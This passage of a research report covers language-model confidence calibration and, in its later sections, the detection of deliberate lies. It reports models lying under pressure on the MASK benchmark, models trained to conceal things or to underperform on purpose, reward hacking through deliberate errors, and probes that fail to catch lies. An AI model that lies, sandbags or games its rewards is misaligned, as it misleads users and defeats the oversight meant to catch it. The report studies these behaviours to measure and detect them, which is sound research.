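The choice of hidden states may matter. Zhou and colleagues combined the hidden states from the tokens the model was most uncertain about, and report that this predicted errors better than the uncertainty scores alone.

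### Correcting confidence after training

Anyone with a set of marked answers can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 in networks that classified images and documents, divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each option by a number $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

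A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and the developer picks the $T$ that best fits the marked answers. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$ to correct a model trained on human feedback, and the same value worked on three different tests. On a question with two options, a $T$ of 2.5 turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

With two options, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so it can't improve the AUROC. This limits how much it can help some recent models. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward only for right answers, and on HotpotQA it had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence every time would get the same figures. Lowering every report to 63% would bring the ECE to zero but, as with Model A earlier, users still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.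 A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about geography.

Conformal prediction uses marked answers differently. It returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. Take $n$ questions with known answers and compute an error score for each, for example 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. To include the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, set the threshold at the

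$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest}$$

of these scores. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th score. This holds whatever the model's quality, but a poor model returns large sets, which are less useful.

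The 90% is an average over questions. A system can meet it with sets that always contain the right answer for the easiest 80% of questions but only half the time for the hardest 20%. A user with a hard question would then have much less protection than the figure suggests.

The guarantee also fails when the questions change. A firm might set its threshold on trivia and then offer the system to people who ask about drug doses. The right answers may then score worse than they did on trivia, and the answer sets could miss them far more than 10% of the time, with nothing in the output to show it. Updating the model without computing a new threshold can cause the same failure. With free text, the system can only choose among the answers it has sampled, so no threshold will help if none of them is right.

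### Training that rewards honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it reports. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error used in the Brier score. With the outcome $y$ and the confidence $p$ defined as before, the reward is

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

Let $q$ be the true probability that the answer is right. By the earlier algebra for the Brier score, the expected reward is

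$$q - \left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

As with the Brier score itself, a truthful report ($p = q$) is best. It earns $q^2$, which rises with $q$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward must include the point for a right answer. With the Brier term alone, an honest report earns $-q(1-q)$ on average, which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns more, because it scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using either the Brier score or a logarithmic score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four.

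The weight given to the Brier term also matters. If the term counts double, an honest report earns $q(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is below one half, so the model gains by failing hard questions on purpose. On a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed, doubling the term cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. We can use the theory to identify which rewards a model could exploit, but not to predict when a model will exploit them.

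Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Reporting 70% confidence amounts to answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging the exam score over all thresholds gives a reward that never favours a deliberate error, whatever the weights. If each threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

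Removing the incentive to cheat doesn't guarantee good results, however. Accuracy on the easy problems in a maths set was only 33% with one reward that met all the conditions set by Tan and colleagues, compared with 53% with a reward for right answers alone.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked a passage needed for the answer, and trained another copy on maths. Wang and colleagues used the same reward to train a newer 8-billion-parameter model on maths. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

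| Training and test questions | Original model | Reward for right answers only | Brier term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA: same kind | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: other kinds | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths: same kind | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths: other kinds | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths: same kind | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
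| Maths: other kinds | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions in all three cases. Adding the Brier term improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. But an ECE between 0.21 and 0.31 is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar questions, their model could give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

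Their method also has the model discuss its uncertainty in writing before it states a number, so they tested how much the discussion helped. On HotpotQA, telling the model trained only for right answers to add one lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the discussion, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Wang and colleagues think this training works less well because the model's stated confidence levels are bunched together. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the outputs it tries, so a model that almost never reports 30% confidence gets almost no feedback on doing so. After training with the Brier term, their model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

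To fix this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. They sample fifty answers to each problem and label each one with a confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If thirty of the fifty are right, each right answer gets a label of 80% and each wrong one 30%. They train the model on the confidence labels for all the answers, but on the reasoning for only the right ones. Adding this step lowered the ECE after reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

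The step improved the average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. Without it, one of those methods left the ECE on other subjects at 0.48, slightly worse than the original model's. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning improved the ECE on other subjects but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. All these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the gains may differ for the largest commercial models.

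### Long answers

A single confidence score is of little use for a biography with ten claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A display of "60%" would be well calibrated, but the reader still wouldn't know which claim to check.

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then took 150 claims from the biographies and scored each one. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might be about something else, such as the person's family instead of their job. The score is the semantic entropy of the answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions.

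This method separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) did, although P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims. It also takes a lot of computation. At two questions per claim, a biography with ten claims needs sixty extra answers, plus the calls that compare them.

Asking the model to rate its confidence in each claim takes far fewer resources. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of twenty people, with a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, though it gave one contradicted claim at least 90%. Five false claims are too few for a firm conclusion. The automatic checker had originally marked twenty claims as contradicted, but the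 researchers overturned fifteen of those verdicts by hand.

A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used for training. Tan and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that trains a model to state its confidence in each sentence. The model is rewarded with a logarithmic score, based on whether a judge finds the sentence factual. If the judge wrongly rejects true sentences, the model learns to be less confident in them.

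Conformal prediction can also work claim by claim. For each of a set of marked answers, developers record the highest confidence the model gave to any false claim, and they compute the threshold from these figures as before. The system then deletes every claim in new answers whose confidence is at or below the threshold. With a 90% target, at least 90% of the edited answers will contain no false claims, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. But if the model often gives false claims 95% confidence, the threshold will be about that high, and the system will delete most of the true claims too.

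## How well does a model's stated confidence separate true answers from false ones?

The value of a confidence signal depends partly on how often an assistant is wrong, and published error rates vary widely. One of the largest tests of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

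Many of those answers may still have been true. The most common problem was missing or unsupportive sources, which affected 31% of answers. The journalists found significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, in 20% of answers, with similar rates for all four assistants. Gemini's much higher overall rate of 76% came mainly from its sourcing. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often answers are false. The assistants may also have improved since. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in six months.

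The rate also varied with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. A good confidence signal would have been lower for the earthquake question. The assistants rarely showed doubt, and they refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study. When asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot named Francis, even though the same answer said he had died in April.

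Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, gives hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) attributes the figures to AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, and puts a Grok 4.20 beta at the low end and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B at the high end. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. The rate therefore mostly reflects how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and a rate of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of all answers were false. On the SimpleQA results given earlier, o4-mini would have a hallucination rate of 99% by this measure and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33%, although their accuracy was almost the same.

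None of these figures shows whether a user could have spotted the errors, and developers publish little data that would. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. This would take little extra work, because most tests already record which answers are right.

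A calibration score still wouldn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which users need to know. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration partly because it would make a model's errors stand out, but that is a benefit of discrimination. Model A in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, and its error didn't stand out. The two researchers consider the AUROC less useful for deployment, but it is more relevant to someone deciding which answers to check.

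### ConfidenceBench

Independent researchers ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for ConfidenceBench and kept them private to keep them out of training data. The questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

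The table shows the best and worst results. The last column gives the Brier score the model in each case would have had if it had always reported its own average accuracy as its confidence. As shown earlier, that score is $a(1-a)$ for an accuracy of $a$.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
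| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The bottom five models scored worse than the random guesser described earlier (0.1875). All five were right more than half the time, so overconfidence must have made their scores much worse. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.06 for a random guesser's wrong answer.

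The last column compares each model's score with the score it would get by giving every answer the same confidence. For a model that gets most questions right, this is a fairer baseline than random guessing, because a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did no better than that baseline. Of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matches Claude Opus 4.6 largely because it is right more often. Its confidence improves on the constant score by 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Opus.

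The volunteer's confidence improved the score by 0.103, more than any model's did. This result comes from only one person, and someone who has just found a passage online has good reason to be confident. But it makes it hard to claim that models now judge their own answers better than people do, even though two models had slightly lower Brier scores than the volunteer.

Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and tended to report higher confidence when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly reported 25% but were right more often than that, perhaps because the answer options contained clues.

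Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since this test. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so the current best may well beat 0.103. But a recent release date doesn't guarantee a better score, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested and came last.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school entrance exam, answering 58.6% correctly. On science trivia and reading comprehension, they did very well and were underconfident, except for the smallest model.

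Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it varies less than accuracy does, so even people who aren't vain will be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

Logic problems differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which they could vary the difficulty alone. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. If the person has reached age $a$, the model guesses age $g$ and the margin is $r$ years, the probability is

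$$\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and ages below $a$ count for nothing. The researchers could therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, where most tests offer only a verdict of right or wrong.

With a margin of 20 years, the models reported an average confidence of 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they reported 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. As the task got harder, their confidence fell by 46 points and the true probability fell by 82. A product that flags every answer below a fixed confidence would tend to flag too many easy answers and too few hard ones.

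The five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, reported about 80% confidence almost regardless of the margin, for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right.

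Writing out the steps can't fully explain the difference between the reasoning and chat models, because the prompts asked the chat models to think step by step too. The reasoning models also tended to be larger. All the models may have seen the life tables in training, so LifeEval scores could be too high for models that remember the tables well.

### Useful for ranking, wrong as probabilities

Research mathematics is an extreme case. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search and several copies running in parallel.

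The researchers later excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and the model had answered two by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%, while its forecasts averaged 61.7%, or about 54 solutions. The proof-checking program Lean accepted all nine proofs, though some of them assume certain geometric facts.

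| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But their AUROC was 0.714, so solved problems tended to have higher forecasts than unsolved ones.

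The forecasts can do well on AUROC even though they are far too high, because AUROC depends only on their order. Subtracting 50 points from every forecast would leave the AUROC at 0.714 and lower the average forecast to 11.7%, close to the real success rate. A mathematician with time for only some of the problems would therefore do better to start with the highest forecasts than to choose at random. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, while a random 17 would include, on average, fewer than two of the nine it solved. But a forecast of 80% did not mean a four-in-five chance of success, since the model failed on most of the problems it rated that highly.

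Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its row in the table lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083, but forecasting 10.3% for every problem lowers it to 0.093. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from correcting the overall level, which nobody could have done without first seeing the results. The ranking adds about 0.01, and that is an overestimate because the row rates come from the same 87 problems.

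The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems it rated most highly, and any such selection will favour those it has overrated. It also made the forecasts before it tried the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in a finished answer. On 75 of the 87, it reported only partial progress and didn't claim a solution. The model often failed because it had found a promising way to simplify a problem and treated that as nearly a proof. The AUROC is also uncertain because the model solved only nine problems.

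### Confidence near 99%, right or wrong

Some models' stated confidence doesn't rank true answers above false ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Of all its answers, 67.9% were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The model resembles Model A in the earlier example, except that Model A was right nine times out of ten.

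Three open models of similar size had AUROCs of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.52 on the same questions, so the problem isn't limited to Apple's model. Size may matter a lot, since the larger DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 separated true answers from false ones far better in the small trivia study by Meyer and colleagues. However, the two studies used different questions, and the small models got far more of theirs wrong.

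Pandey and colleagues looked for other clues that a user might notice. They compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers, all given with high confidence, on 15 visible features such as length, readability and hedging. A classifier that used all 15 had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. When they asked Apple's model 110 questions with a false premise, for example about something that doesn't exist, it answered confidently 69% of the time.

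Asking the model the same question five times and comparing the answers worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school maths. For DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, agreement among answers was the weaker signal, so a developer can't assume that the best signal for one model will be best for another.

### Rewording the prompt

Even a confidence score that separates true answers from false ones well may depend on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, scores moved by 20 points or more for between 4% and 9% of answers. The effect on how well the scores separated true from false answers was inconsistent, with one rewording raising DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.94 but lowering Sonnet's from 0.96 to 0.93.

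Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, seem to report the opposite. They gave 11 models ten wordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much the models' stated confidence varied when the answer kept its meaning. The standard deviation was only one or two points on SciQ and PopQA, two of their four question sets. But they reworded the request for an answer, whereas Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence. Neither study reworded the question itself, which is the part users write.

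A confidence score can be steady and still be poor. On PopQA, the stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.66. A score that is always near the top of the scale can't vary much, so Apple's model would probably look very steady on this test.

Xia and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question to see whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. Confidence differed by only about 3 to 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The models' confidence seems to have depended mainly on the question rather than the answer.

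Such a score can still do well on the usual measures. Suppose that each question has a chance $c$ of getting a right answer, that $c$ varies evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model reports $c$ whatever it answers. It is then perfectly calibrated. Right answers have scores with density $2c$, and a share $2c - c^2$ of the wrong answers score below $c$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

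Xia and colleagues got the same figure in a simulation. A user could rely on this score to decide which questions need checking. But if a user asked the same question twice and got two different answers, both would show the same confidence.

### Reasoning and abstention

The LifeEval results suggest that reasoning improves calibration. ConfidenceBench offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model, GPT-5, at different reasoning settings. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs.

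AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It measures whether models decline questions that have no answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say it shows that fine-tuning for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining and lead to confident hallucinations.

Both results can be true because the tests measure different behaviour. A calibration test requires the model to answer and measures how well its confidence matches the outcome, while an abstention test checks only whether it answers. Suppose someone asks how long a journey takes without giving the speed. A model that assumes a speed, calculates a time and reports 20% confidence adds only 0.04 to its Brier total, but it fails the abstention test.

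Training can make a model's stated confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, but longer reasoning may still give the model more information about how likely its answer is to be right.

This doesn't explain the confident hallucinations, which are also failures of calibration. The type of question probably matters. In LifeEval and ConfidenceBench every question has an answer, so more work can bring the model closer to it. If a question has no answer, more work may just produce a more convincing wrong answer. The training experiments by Damani and colleagues described earlier also showed that rewarding only right answers worsened calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question. A good score on answerable questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a question with a false premise.

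### What a flag would catch

A deployer can warn users by flagging every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and the flag marks 70% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones.

| | False | True | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Unmarked | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 marked answers are false, or 16%. The flag marks false answers at a much higher rate than true ones, but there are 19 times as many true answers to mark. If $f$ is the share of answers that are false, $h$ the share of false answers that the flag marks and $m$ the share of true answers that it marks, then

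$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{marked}) = \frac{hf}{hf + m(1-f)}$$

This flag is fairly good by the standards of the tests above. A signal with only two levels has an AUROC of $(1 + h - m)/2$, which is 0.75 here, slightly higher than for the conjecture forecasts. A user who checks all 225 marked answers will find 35 of the 50 errors, while checking 225 answers at random would find about 11. Of the unmarked answers, 1.9% are false, compared with 5% of all the answers. But about five out of six warnings are false alarms, and 15 false answers carry no warning.

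The same flag would look more trustworthy on an assistant that made more mistakes, because a larger share of the answers it marked would be false. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were false, about the rate of significant inaccuracy that the EBU found in news answers, the flag would mark 300 answers, and 47% of them would be false. Of the 700 unmarked answers, 60 (8.6%) would be false. In practice, the shares of false and true answers that the flag marks (70% and 20% here) would also change, because harder questions somewhat lower a model's confidence and push more answers, both true and false, below the threshold. A deployer would need to measure both rates on the questions its own users ask.

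## Can confidence signals or lie detectors reveal a deliberate lie?

A warning flag based on stated confidence works only if the model reports its confidence sincerely, and calibration tests rely on the same assumption. A model that gives an answer it represents as false could also misstate its confidence in it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 950 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If ten of the right answers are replaced with lies, also marked 95%, the ECE rises only to 0.01, and the lies have the same stated confidence as every other answer.

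A calibration score also covers only the questions in the test. A model may answer those honestly and still lie when it has a reason to, for example when a deployer has told it to protect a product's reputation. To find lies, researchers have to compare a model's statements with what it internally represents as true.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark for this purpose. It has about 1,500 scenarios, 500 of them private. Each concerns a fact that anyone can check and includes a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. In one, the model has to defend a falsehood it has already told. In another, hidden instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell a false story.

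The researchers record the model's reply under pressure, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. A second language model identifies the answer given in each reply, and a program compares those answers. Evasive replies don't count as lies.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer therefore can't expect lying to disappear as models learn more facts.

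These rates don't measure how often chatbots lie in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke lies. The automatic scoring is also imperfect. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict matched theirs 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier reply had been honest. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

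All these models date from early 2025 or before. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 334 MASK scenarios, without telling them to say anything false. It counted 27% of Qwen3-32B's replies as deceptive, 22% of GLM-4.7-Flash's and 8% of GPT-OSS-20B's. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier, higher ones, because the study used only two of the six kinds of scenario and scored replies differently.

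### Low belief, strong commitment

Asad and colleagues found that asking a model how confident it is in its answer often reveals a deliberate lie, if the question is specific enough. They asked for two ratings with every answer. "Belief" is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, however persuasive it sounds. "Commitment" is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. The two ratings would usually agree if the speaker were sincere, but might differ if the speaker were lying.

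The study tested three open models on MASK and two other benchmarks. ThoughtCrime presents ethically charged choices, and DeceptionBench puts models under conflicting pressures in areas such as healthcare and economics. Only some prompts asked for a false answer. GPT-5-Nano then read each question and the tested model's written reasoning and answer, and judged whether that model was trying to mislead.

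When the models followed an instruction to give a false answer, their average belief in it was between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their commitment to it was much higher. Just telling Qwen3-32B to report the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment to deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell slightly, from 0.07 to 0.05.

Commitment also seems to matter to readers. Annotators who couldn't see the ratings compared pairs of deceptive replies to the same prompt. In 78% of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the reply with higher commitment. The replies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the commitment persuaded them. But readers who judge an answer by the model's commitment to it are probably using the wrong signal.

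Low belief was a better detector of deceptive replies, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the researchers included prompts that asked for falsehoods and up to 0.89 when the deception arose without such a request. The 0.99 is probably too high because it pools replies to different prompts, so the ratings may partly reflect which instruction the model received. The 0.89 is also the best case. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROC was 0.72 on DeceptionBench and 0.83 on MASK.

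The ratings might have been low only because the instruction to deceive was still in the model's context. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its question and answer again in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Qwen and GLM's average belief in their uninstructed deceptive answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers.

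Low belief doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest guess, since a model should also report low belief when it is unsure. This hardly matters to someone deciding what to check, because they have reason to doubt the answer either way.

False answers are a bigger problem when the model reports high belief in them. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared in the prompt. Two of these models, one based on Gemma and one on Qwen, rated their belief in the false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average. For the Qwen model, no confidence measure separated the false answers from the true ones much better than chance.

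Those answers are lies under the earlier definition for users, because the same model answers correctly without the cue. Asad and colleagues think the models behave as though they believe the answers they were trained to give. If so, their reports of high belief are sincere, and asking about confidence will not expose the error.

### Probes for deception

Researchers can also train a probe on the model's internal states, using examples of honesty and deception instead of right and wrong answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. The model processes the same factual sentence twice, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers discard the end of the sentence, where it becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction.

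With the usual instructions, this probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from a 9-billion-parameter model. On MASK's known facts it scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. Natarajan and colleagues tried many other instructions, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that required already knowing which replies were lies. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

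A lie detector can also score well by picking up something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Six of the probes separated the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could do this by recognising the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, one probe dropped from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33, while two others stayed close to 0.9.

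All eight failed at least one further test, often because they were partly tracking whether a reply followed instructions. The researchers trained a new probe on examples in which true answers broke the instructions, and it scored 0.98 on the character test. It also passed the further tests perfectly, though the researchers had designed its training with those tests in mind.

How much access a lie detector needs matters to anyone outside the developer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on lies that four open models were instructed to tell. Detectors that used only the text of the replies had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Adding internal states from one layer brought most of the further improvement, and detectors with full access and the most training data reached 0.99. Those same detectors averaged 0.67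 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, where adding training examples tended to make them slightly worse.

### Follow-up questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie. A small classifier then used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" to predict whether the earlier statement was a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.76 for this method on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

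Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also developed a more direct variant. They ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and apply a probe to its internal states as it answers yes or no. The model may deny lying, but the probe doesn't depend on its answer.

They compared both methods with a standard deception probe and with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the model's reasoning and reply. In one set of tests, a prompt told or encouraged the model to lie about trivia it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In another, they trained 13 models to conceal something. One behaved as though the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly at maths when the question was in English.

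The table gives median balanced accuracy and the AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.50 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
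| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

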